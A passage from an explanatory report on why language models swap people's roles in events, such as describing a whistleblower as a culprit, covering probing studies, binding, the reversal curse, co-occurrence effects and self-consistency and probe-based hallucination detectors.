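| Reversed roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

They fed the sentences to the models and recorded the list of numbers each model computed at a single token, such as the final full stop, where the model can use information from the whole sentence. Then they measured how closely the numbers for each variant matched those for the original.

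In all four models, "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles, than to "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps them. When 120 people rated how similar such pairs were, they found sentences that kept the roles more similar than sentences that reversed them. They rated the reversed sentence about as different from the original as "The attorney was rescued by the writer", which reverses the roles and also changes the words and structure.

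This doesn't show that the models had lost track of the roles. Two sentences with the same words and structure will produce similar numbers overall, but a few of those numbers could still encode who saved whom.

To look for such a record, the researchers wrote another 1,200 sentences with 12 structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a simple classifier to decide, from a model's numbers for two sentences, whether the same person did the giving in both. The classifier learned from 10 of the structures and was tested on the other two, so it couldn't succeed by picking up a quirk of one structure. The researchers repeated this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures.

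The classifier's accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best result came from one layer of GPT-2, where average accuracy was probably between 59 and 67 percent. Even there, accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on the two test structures, which suggests that the classifier had not found a general record of the roles.

BERT's attention heads contained much clearer information. Each head controls how much every word draws on every other word. Given these weights from a single head, the classifier was right 79 percent of the time. For comparison, about 70 percent of people rated sentence pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles. In that head, the verb drew more on the agent than on the patient in most sentence structures, wherever the agent stood. The researchers examined heads only in BERT because words in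 the other three models can't draw on words that come later.

BERT can therefore extract thematic roles, but they have little influence on how it represents a sentence overall. It is unclear how far this applies to current chatbots, which are much larger and go through further training. Denning and colleagues also deliberately avoided asking models questions such as "Who saved the author?", because a wrong answer might only mean that the model had misinterpreted the question. But the answer is what matters to a person whom a chatbot describes falsely.

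*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested whether BERT's predictions depend on who did what to whom. It gave BERT 88 unfinished sentences, including "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" and the same sentence with "customer" and "waitress" swapped. "Served" is a good ending only for the original. The larger version of BERT gave the good ending a higher probability in the original sentence than in the reversed one for 86 percent of the pairs, but by more than one percentage point for only 43 percent. "Served" was its top prediction for both versions of the restaurant sentence.

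GPT-2 Small did worse in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024). Its predictions changed when the researchers replaced a noun, but not when they swapped the two participants in the sentence.

### Asking models who did what

Early chatbots and their predecessors often gave wrong answers to simple questions about who did what. In *The Curious Case of Control*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) gave models from the GPT-3 era sentences like "Avery told Casey to come" and asked who came. The largest group of models tended to choose the person named first. In this sentence that is Avery, which is wrong, although the same rule gives the right answer for "Avery promised Casey to come".

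Newer models do much better, but unlikely events can still cause errors. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested seven models with yes-or-no questions about plausible and implausible events. For example, a model might read "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and then be asked "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" The correct answer is no.

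The researchers then made the task harder by inserting sums between the words for the models to solve too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell more for implausible sentences than for plausible ones in four of the six sentence types. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency but answered almost everything correctly. GPT-4o often failed on passives. Emura and Sugawara point out that without the small grammatical words, the cocktail sentence becomes "bartender blend cocktail", which describes a normal event.

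These results don't show how often the models misread ordinary sentences. The researchers left out any model that scored below 70 percent on implausible sentences without sums, and any sentence type on which a model scored below 80 percent. They also tested sentences with sums between the words, which news articles don't have. An earlier study that simply made the sentences longer found lower accuracy, but no greater reliance on plausibility.

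*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested both groups on sentences with the invented verb "blorked", so that the verb's meaning would give little help. The models were less accurate on passive sentences than on active ones, whereas people's accuracy did not reliably differ between the two.

### Two people in one sentence

Reading about several people also requires binding, or tracking which attribute or role belongs to which entity. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Slot Machines* with texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The models had to complete statements like "Alice is the one who prepares". People find this easy, but it requires linking the single word "food" to two people and two actions.

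Qwen3-32B, the smallest model tested, scored barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when each action had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."

A newspaper could easily print "Marrowby reported and the harbour master denied the theft". A model that failed to link each person to the right action might write that Marrowby denied the theft, which would make her sound like a suspect.

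Experiments on the internals of Qwen3-32B suggest a reason for such failures. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the numbers the model computed for the words about Bob also contained information about Alice. But the model's answer to who was tall changed only when researchers altered the numbers for the words about Alice, not when they altered those for the words about Bob. A model can therefore hold information that it doesn't use to answer a question, so the role information in BERT's attention heads may not affect BERT's predictions either.

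Language models have more trouble tracking who goes with what when a text lists many pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine open models with texts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and questions like "Who loves pie?" Earlier work had suggested that models find the answer by position. Pie is in the second pair, so the answer is the person in the second pair. With 20 pairs, position explained the models' behaviour well at the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20 percent of it in the middle, where the position signal blurred into neighbouring pairs. The models compensated by also using links between the words themselves.

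These percentages come from experiments that altered a model's internal state, so they don't measure how often models make mistakes in normal use. But they suggest that a person who appears in the middle of a long article about many people may be easier to confuse with someone mentioned nearby.

### When a text contradicts expectations

A reader who sees "The mother gave the candle the daughter" will probably assume the writer meant that the daughter received the candle. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT interpreted sentences of this kind in the more plausible way 92 percent of the time. This is sensible when the writer has made a typing error, but it could also lead a model to misread a true report of an unusual event.

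The clearest recent evidence that expectations can make models reverse roles comes from images. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 generated pictures of unlikely events, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. Models had to choose between a correct description and one with the roles reversed. People were right 95 percent of the time. Four leading commercial models scored between 81 and 89 percent, but open models without a reasoning step scored between 33 and 48 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so these open models favored the more familiar event over the one in the picture.

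Reasoning before answering helped the open models but didn't remove the problem. Sometimes the reasoning reached the correct description, but the final answer reversed it. Some models also rejected the correct description because the event seemed impossible.

The commercial models made far fewer mistakes with text than with pictures. When Ling and colleagues replaced each picture with the written description used to generate it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose correctly about 98 percent of the time. This is good evidence that such models can follow a text that contradicts their expectations. But the descriptions were written to make the reversal unmistakable, whereas a newspaper article may mention a person's role only once.

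Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested whether language models make more mistakes when they write up unexpected facts. They put facts about Czech and Slovak subjects in the form "subject, relation, object", then made false versions by swapping in other real people, places or dates, and fictional versions with invented names. They had nine open models turn the facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

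The models were almost as faithful to the false facts as to the true ones, although the researchers had expected them to be less so. Another language model, Kimi K3, rated each output's faithfulness to the given facts from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for true facts and 4.44 for false ones. Telling the models to treat the given facts as authoritative made almost no difference.

The gap was more than three times as large when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge, but its judgments matched human ratings less closely, so the smaller figure is more credible.

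A model may not be able to disbelieve a false fact if it doesn't know the true one, and even the best model correctly classified only 54 percent of the inputs as true, false or fictional, when guessing would give about 33 percent. The researchers therefore also grouped the results by what each model itself had classified as true or false. For the largest models, the average rating was 4.94 for inputs they had classified as true and 4.92 for those they had classified as false. The difference was larger for small models, at 3.88 against 3.44.

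Kimi K3 also labelled the type of each error. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which it found a reversed relation, such as the buyer described as the seller.

| Size of model | Input the model classified as true | As fictional | As false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion weights) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Medium | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Small | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Model size mattered more than whether a model had classified the input as true or false. The large models reversed relations twice as often in inputs they had classified as false, but both rates were very low, and the researchers warn that the error labels are less stable than the ratings.

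Memory did override the input in individual cases. When the input gave a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620. The same behaviour would be harmful if the source were right and the model's memory wrong.

The study swapped names and dates at random, which doesn't test the kind of expectation that might matter most for a whistleblower. A model with no memory of Marrowby may still have learned that people named in articles about a theft are often suspects. The study also presented each fact with its subject, relation and object in a fixed order, so the models didn't have to work out the roles from ordinary prose.

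### Long articles and merged pages

Summaries of real articles contain far more errors than these short tests suggest. Volunteers checked summaries of 1,500 news articles for *NTS-CoT* (2026), which develops a method for summarising news as a timeline, and found that 28.6 percent contradicted the article or added something that was not in it. They also checked 300 summaries of the events of a particular date, and 23.7 percent left out information.

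An omission can be as damaging as a false statement. If a summary mentions Marrowby and the theft but leaves out that she told the police, readers may draw the wrong conclusion even though every sentence in it is true.

The volunteers didn't count swapped roles separately. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorted summary errors into more detailed types and found that wrong entities and wrong statements about entities were common, while grammatical errors were rare. A swapped role could fall into either common type, so how often swaps happen remains unknown.

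*LongNovel* (2026), a test based on summaries of long novels, treats "role swapping" as a separate type of error. But it uses swaps deliberately inserted by a language model to test whether other systems can find them, so their number doesn't indicate how often a model would make this error by itself.

### Search summaries that misreport their sources

A link to a correct page is weak evidence that a search summary has the roles right. James Keene, for example, alleges that Google's summaries falsely said he had received a life sentence. The alleged error could have come from the model's memory, from a different retrieved page, or from a binding failure that attached another person's sentence to him.

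Model size probably matters. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, small models reversed relations about four to seven times as often as large ones. If a search company used a small model to save time and money, it would probably get more roles wrong, even if its best model rarely made these errors.

If a search engine wrote a million summaries a day about events involving named people and reversed a role in 0.5 percent of them, it would make 5,000 of these errors a day. Most would be harmless, such as naming the wrong team as the winner of a match, but some would describe a witness as a suspect.

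Martin Bernklau's case may involve a different difficulty. In nearly all of these tests, a sentence states what each participant did, but a court reporter's name appears above an article about someone else's crime, often with no verb connecting the reporter to anything in it. The model has to infer from the layout that the name is the writer's, and retrieval may remove the layout before the model receives the text.

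## Why does a remembered event come back with its roles reversed?

When ChatGPT falsely named Brian Hood among the guilty in the bribery affair he had reported, it almost certainly drew on parametric memory rather than a misread page. The most likely explanation is that training linked his name strongly to the affair but only weakly to his role in it, so the model gave him the role people most often have in bribery stories. Experiments on other kinds of facts support this explanation, but no published study appears to have tested it on people's roles in events.

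The reversal curse is a memory failure in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction can't retrieve it in the other. It is a different error from role inversion, but it could make role inversions more likely.

### Words that appear together

A model can learn that two words often appear together without learning how they are related. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested how often this leads to wrong answers. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and three smaller models. All four were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so they could count how many documents contained both the subject of a fact and each possible answer. They then had the models complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is" for facts covering 41 relations, including birthplaces, capitals and owners.

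A crude rule did surprisingly well. Always choosing the answer that shared the most documents with the subject gave the right answer about 60 percent of the time, when the choice was limited to answers of the right kind. GPT-J did about as well as this rule. Some of its errors show why the rule can fail:

| Sentence to complete | Right answer (documents shared with the subject) | GPT-J's wrong answer (documents shared with the subject) |
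|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. This rose to 95 percent for facts whose right answer appeared in only about 1 percent of the subject's documents. The 95 percent is partly due to the right answers being so rare, since almost any wrong answer would share more documents with the subject. GPT-J's wrong answers to these questions appeared, on average, in 26 percent of the subject's documents, which is stronger evidence that co-occurrence contributes to the errors. But co-occurrence can't explain all of GPT-J's errors, since in most of them the wrong answer shared no more documents with the subject than the right answer did.

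Larger models, including GPT-4, also did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared together in the Pile, although the Pile was only a stand-in for these models' secret training data. Training the models further on the facts raised accuracy overall, but the rare facts remained the hardest. Kang and Choi then left out up to half of the facts, those whose subject and answer appeared together most often, so that the rare ones would count for more. This helped GPT-J memorise the rare facts it trained on but did not help it recall other rare facts.

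Zhang, Li and Wu similarly conclude in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models learning new facts from a small number of texts tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact itself. A model is in much the same situation when little has been written about a person.

Kang and Choi did not change what the models read in pretraining, so they could show only a correlation. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on knowledge overshadowing provide causal evidence because they controlled how often each fact occurred in training. Applying these results to role inversion is an inference, because none of the studies examined what part a person played in an event.

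### A whistleblower among the convicted

Suppose the theft at Tilda Marrowby's harbour office had instead been a large bribery scandal, and a model's training data contained 100 accurate articles naming her. A typical one reads, "The court convicted three managers of bribery after hearing evidence from Marrowby."

| Word | Invented articles that contain both the word and Marrowby's name |
|---|---|
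| bribery | 95 |
| convicted | 70 |
| whistleblower | 5 |

A program that only counted words would not track whom the court convicted, so it would link Marrowby with "convicted" 14 times as strongly as with "whistleblower", although no article says that she was convicted.

Language models also use grammar and word order, so they usually learn more than this. Suppose that a model has picked up some evidence of Marrowby's role from phrases such as "told the police". It has also learned from other bribery stories that they name 20 offenders for every whistleblower. The odds that it describes her as an offender could then be:

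odds of "offender" against "whistleblower" = 20 ÷ strength of the evidence for "whistleblower"

If phrases like "told the police" are 10 times as common around whistleblowers as around offenders, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of "offender". A model that chose between the two roles at these odds would falsely call Marrowby an offender two times out of three. If they were 200 times as common, the odds would be 1 to 10 and the model would give the false answer about 9 percent of the time. A real model does not explicitly calculate these odds, but the example shows how a common role can outweigh correct but weak evidence.

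It also suggests that more coverage would not necessarily protect Marrowby. Another 100 reports of the managers' convictions that mentioned her only in passing might strengthen the wrong link. A few articles that clearly described her as the whistleblower would probably help more.

If this explanation is right, most errors should turn rare roles into common ones. Models should describe whistleblowers, witnesses and reporters as culprits much more often than they describe culprits as whistleblowers. The known cases fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence because a convicted person would have little reason to complain if a chatbot falsely called them a whistleblower.

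### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts and after it in another set of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A third set gave each fact in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

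The researchers then asked about the first two sets in both directions:

| Order in training | Correct when the question used the same order | Correct when the question used the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When the name had come first in training and the question gave only the description, accuracy was near zero, and the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the data. Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller versions of GPT-3, with a Llama model and with a much larger set of facts.

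The likely reason is that a model learns to predict later words from earlier ones. The sentence about Daphne Barrington trains it to produce the film title after her name, but not her name after the title. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for a very simple model that learns the two-word text "A B". As training continues, the probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of A after B stays at 1 divided by the number of words in the vocabulary, the same as random guessing.

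Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them correctly 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of a celebrity and a parent. When they gave the parent's name and asked for the child, GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33 percent of the pairs, even though they counted a question as correct if any of ten attempts was right. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

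OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid answering some questions about private people, which could explain part of the difference. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The curse affects only facts recalled from memory, and models can usually reverse a fact that appears in the prompt.

### Newer models and training methods

Recent commercial models do much better on well-known facts. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it had stored. It recalled 82.9 percent when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. When the model generated intermediate text before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list of answers, so GPT-5 seems to have stored the link but had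 trouble producing the name.

Part of the improvement may come from the training data, since the web often states well-known facts in both orders. Jeon and colleagues trained several models further on facts in a single order, then tested both orders. These are the results on T-REx, a set of facts about many kinds of subjects:

| Model | Type | Correct in the trained order | Correct in the reverse order |
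|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Predicts the next word | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Predicts the next word | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Predicts the next word | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |

Masked diffusion models learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, but they can still show the reversal curse. *DiffER* (2026) reports that a diffusion model's accuracy collapsed on direct reverse questions such as "Whose parent is B?"

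Tilda Marrowby is more like an invented celebrity than like Tom Cruise in this respect. Her two newspaper articles may state a fact about her in only one order, and even a model that does well on famous people may be unable to retrieve that fact in the other order.

Several training methods reduce the problem in models that predict the next word. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but the names intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised the success of a model with a billion weights on reverse questions from almost zero to 50 percent by changing its training data.

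*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied a method that hides some of the words in a text and trains the model to restore them. After this training on facts about invented celebrities, a model with 4 billion weights answered 45 percent of the reverse questions correctly. But accuracy was zero if the training never hid the name that the reverse question asked for. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely connected than two unrelated facts. The model seems to have learned the reverse as a separate fact.

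A model could also fail at reversal because it hasn't learned what words such as "father" and "son" mean. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small models from scratch on invented families. After reading only "A is the father of B", the best models answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95 percent of the time, so they had learned how the two words are related. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question reversed the order of the people, so the main problem was word order rather than meaning.

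### Can the curse cause a role inversion?

The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve a fact, whereas a role inversion is a false statement. For example, a model that has learned "Marrowby reported the manager" shows the reversal curse if it can't answer "Who reported the manager?" and produces a role inversion if it falsely states that the manager reported Marrowby.

A correct reversal changes the order but keeps the roles, as when "Marrowby reported the manager" becomes "The manager was reported by Marrowby". Swapping the names usually changes the meaning, and *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that few ordinary sentences can be reversed that way. Jeon and colleagues use "over-reversal" to mean reversing a fact when the result doesn't follow from it. A role inversion is closer to the opposite of the reversal curse, because the model reverses too much instead of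 too little.

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran what seems to be the closest published test. They checked whether models that had largely overcome the curse had merely learned that two names belong together. One training sentence, written with nonsense words, was "femp are more dangerous than glon". When then given "glon are more dangerous than", the models never answered "femp". They also never made the equivalent mistake in a simpler test with abstract symbols.

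This is good evidence that learning to reverse facts does not automatically make a model swap roles. But the training data included many facts in both directions, which may have taught the models to distinguish the two directions. Nonsense words also have no usual role, unlike a person named in a story about bribery.

*RECALL* (2025) reports a result that points slightly the other way. Its researchers trained a model on facts written as number codes, each linking two partners by a relation, in normal and reversed order. The model found the right partner every time, even when they replaced the relation's code with the code for its inverse. It had apparently linked the partners without relying on the exact relation between them, which could produce a false answer if the partners had different roles.

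Reversing the training text might carry a risk. If a program reverses "Marrowby reported Smith" and keeps the names intact, the result is "Smith reported Marrowby", which is false. A model therefore has to distinguish reversed text from normal text. *RECALL* describes special tokens that mark the direction of each text. It is unknown whether reverse training has ever caused a role inversion.

The curse could also contribute indirectly. Newspapers often put a person's role before their name, as in "The whistleblower, Tilda Marrowby, told the court". When GPT-3's training text put the description first, the model almost never produced the description from the name. If a user asks, "Who is Tilda Marrowby?", a model might likewise fail to retrieve "whistleblower" and, through co-occurrence, give the most common role in bribery cases instead. Experiments support the failed retrieval and the co-occurrence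 effect separately, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

### When one person has two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest a deeper cause, which is that a model can fail to connect the different representations it forms of the same person. When Marrowby's name is the subject of a sentence, the model's early layers combine the name's tokens into a representation of her, but when the model has to predict her name, it forms a representation of her in its later layers. If the two don't match, which Wang and Sun call inconsistency, the model may treat "Marrowby reported the manager" and "The manager was reported by Marrowby" as unrelated facts.

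The second problem they describe is entanglement, in which learning about one person also changes the representation of another. In a simplified analysis of a single layer, they show that one training step changes the representation of person *a* by:

change in *a* = −η × [(α·α) × *a*'s gradient + (α·β) × *b*'s gradient]

Here α and β are the lists of numbers that the names of *a* and *b* activate in that layer, and η is the size of the step. A gradient measures how the error changes as a representation changes, and training moves in the opposite direction to reduce the error. The product α·β measures how much the two names' activations overlap.

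Suppose α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1). Then α·α is 2 and α·β is 1, so the change to *a* weights *b*'s gradient half as much as *a*'s own. If the names had no overlap, α·β would be 0 and learning about *b* would leave *a* unchanged.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun first replaced names with symbols, one for each invented entity and relation, so the model did not have to work out which name meant which entity. An ordinary model then learned to reverse facts it had seen in only one direction. It scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first and 0.5 would mean it always ranked second.

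They then gave the entities two-part names, like a first name and a surname, with each part shared by ten entities. Accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0 percent, however many layers the model had.

Their proposed solution has two parts. In the first, the model predicts its own internal representation of the answer instead of the words of the name, which encourages it to represent an entity in the same way as a subject and as an answer. This let the model reverse many facts, but it did worse when it had more layers or when more entities shared each part of a name. The second part is a memory layer that stores different names almost completely separately. This layer improved the results greatly, but didn't help without the first part.

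Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solution is tailored to this task. It requires knowing in advance where in the model the representations form. It also requires every name to belong to exactly one entity, so it would not separate two women who are both called Tilda Marrowby.

These experiments measured whether models could retrieve facts, not whether they made false statements about roles. Inconsistency could explain why a model loses track of Marrowby's role when her position in the sentence changes. Entanglement could more easily explain why it confuses her with someone with a similar name. Neither explains by itself why the false role would be the culprit's.

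### How models link people to attributes in a text

Researchers know more about how a model links people to attributes while it processes a text. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model gives each person and their attribute a matching internal tag, called a binding ID. Given "Marrowby is the witness and Smith is the suspect", a model might attach tag 1 to "Marrowby" and "witness", and tag 2 to "Smith" and "suspect". To answer who the suspect is, it would look for the person with the same tag as "suspect".

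When the internal states for two attributes were swapped, the model still paired each attribute with the right entity. This suggests that it relied on tags and not on position.

Later studies found that the order in which entities appear matters too. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a part of the model's internal state that mainly records whether an entity came first, second or third in the text. Changing this part changed which attribute the model linked to which entity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that models rely partly on position, and this held for models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights.

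If a tag or position signal fails, a model could give Marrowby the suspect's role. However, all of these experiments concern text in the prompt, so they don't show what remains in the weights after training on such a text. Research on binding doesn't yet show whether training stored Hood's role at all, which is the important question in his case.

### Which explanation has the most direct evidence?

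No explanation has been tested on actual role inversions, but some come closer than others:

1. Co-occurrence combined with a default role has the most direct support. In controlled experiments, making one answer more common caused models to give it falsely in place of a rarer one. The missing step is to repeat this with roles such as culprit and whistleblower.
2. The reversal curse could cause a model to lose the true role when the training text put the role before the name. The curse itself is well established for facts that appear in one order, but its effect on false accusations is untested.
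3. Inconsistent and entangled representations may be a cause of the curse. The evidence comes from invented entities, and the link to role inversion is less direct.
4. Failures of binding can explain errors in reading a text, but there is little evidence that they carry over into memory.

The idea that the reversal curse directly makes models swap roles has the least support, because Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for such swaps and found none.

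No published study appears to have traced a real role inversion inside a model. That would require finding where the model stored the link between the person and the event, checking whether it had also stored the true role, and showing that changing one of these corrected the answer. Hood's case would be a good one to study, but outside researchers have no access to the weights or training data of the model that produced the false claim.

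## Can these errors be detected from the model's own answers or internal states?

Software can often detect invented facts about little-known people without looking anything up, either by comparing the model's answers to the same question repeated several times or by reading the model's internal state. Both methods do much worse when the model's wrong answer draws on something it has learned about the person, which is probably how most role inversions from memory arise. When false claims are rare, most warnings from even a fairly good detector are mistaken.

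Most studies evaluate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1.0.

### Comparing several answers

After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", it may spread its probabilities over many occupations, so that repeated samples differ. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this difference into a detector:

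1. Generate an answer and split it into sentences.
2. Ask the same question 20 more times, sampling at random.
3. For each sentence and each new answer, ask a language model whether the answer supports the sentence. Count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. Average these numbers to get the sentence's score. A score near 1 suggests that the model made the sentence up.

Researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that contain errors, averaged over strict and loose settings of the detector. Flagging sentences at random would score 73, GPT-3's own token probabilities scored up to 87.5, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4. But the researchers chose subjects from the longest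 fifth of the articles in the collection to exclude very obscure ones, so the test left out the people who matter most to this report.

Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures disagreement between meanings instead of checking one answer against the rest. Software samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates:

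semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the probability of a group, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. The simplest version uses the share of sampled answers in the group as p, so it works with commercial chatbots whose probabilities users can't see.

### Five biographies of Tilda Marrowby

Suppose a chatbot writes five biographies of Tilda Marrowby and software compares one claim from each. In the SelfCheckGPT column, the software checks the claim from the first biography against those from the other four.

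| Invented set of five answers | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Novelist", "writer of novels", "botanist", "painter", "judge" (all false) | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Thief in the first four (false), whistleblower in the fifth (true) | 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Thief in all five (false) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Whistleblower in all five (true) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

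In the top row, "novelist" and "writer of novels" mean the same thing, so they form one group with a share of 0.4, and the other three answers have a share of 0.2 each. The entropy is −(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five answers. Only one of the other four biographies supports "novelist", so the SelfCheckGPT score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

The last two rows get identical scores, although one is a false accusation and the other is true. Both methods measure how much the answers vary, so they can't distinguish an error the model repeats every time from a fact.

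Real biographies are harder to compare because one may describe a person's family and the next their career. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues dealt with this by splitting each biography into separate claims. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions.

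One test of semantic entropy used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy identified the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. In a larger test with short questions and older open models, its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version based on exact wording rather than meaning.

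These results are mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 made far more errors than current models. But the method's main limitation still applies. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

Comparing a model's answers to the same prompt may also do little to detect errors in search summaries. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that methods based on such comparisons did little better than chance on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. A model that misreads a page may well make the same mistake in every answer, so comparing the answers would not reveal it.

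### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a model computes at each token and estimates whether the text is false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. Their basic probe calculates:

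probability that a token is part of an invented entity = σ(w · h + b)

The list h contains the model's internal numbers at that token, from a layer near the end. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

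To get training examples, the researchers asked open models for long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each entity as supported or not. For the stronger probe, the researchers also trained small additions to the model itself. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B on new questions.

| Detector | AUROC | Invented entities caught when 10% of the supported ones trigger false alarms |
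|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Basic probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Stronger probe | 0.90 | 72% |

The basic probe adds almost no computation, whereas semantic entropy requires the model to generate many extra answers. When the researchers tested the labelling process by planting errors in Wikipedia passages, it found 81 percent of them and wrongly marked 16 percent of the unchanged entities. The biographical questions were about famous people, so it is unclear how well the probes would do on someone like Marrowby.

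The researchers also used the probe to make a model abstain whenever a token's score was too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing the number of false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider the probes too unreliable to use in real products.

Role inversions pose a further problem because every entity in them can be real. In the false sentence "Tilda Marrowby stole money from the harbour office", the person, the office and the money all exist. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors wrongly link real entities, leaving no single invented entity to detect. Their labelling process sometimes marked whole phrases in such cases, so the probes may catch some of them, but there is no separate figure for these errors.

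Prasad, Watts and colleagues built on this work in *Features as Rewards* (2026). One probe finds the factual claims in the text, and another estimates whether each is false. If the second probe flags a claim, the model has to choose whether to keep, withdraw or correct it. The researchers also used probes to reward good corrections during training. The whole system reduced false claims from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, by 58 percent.

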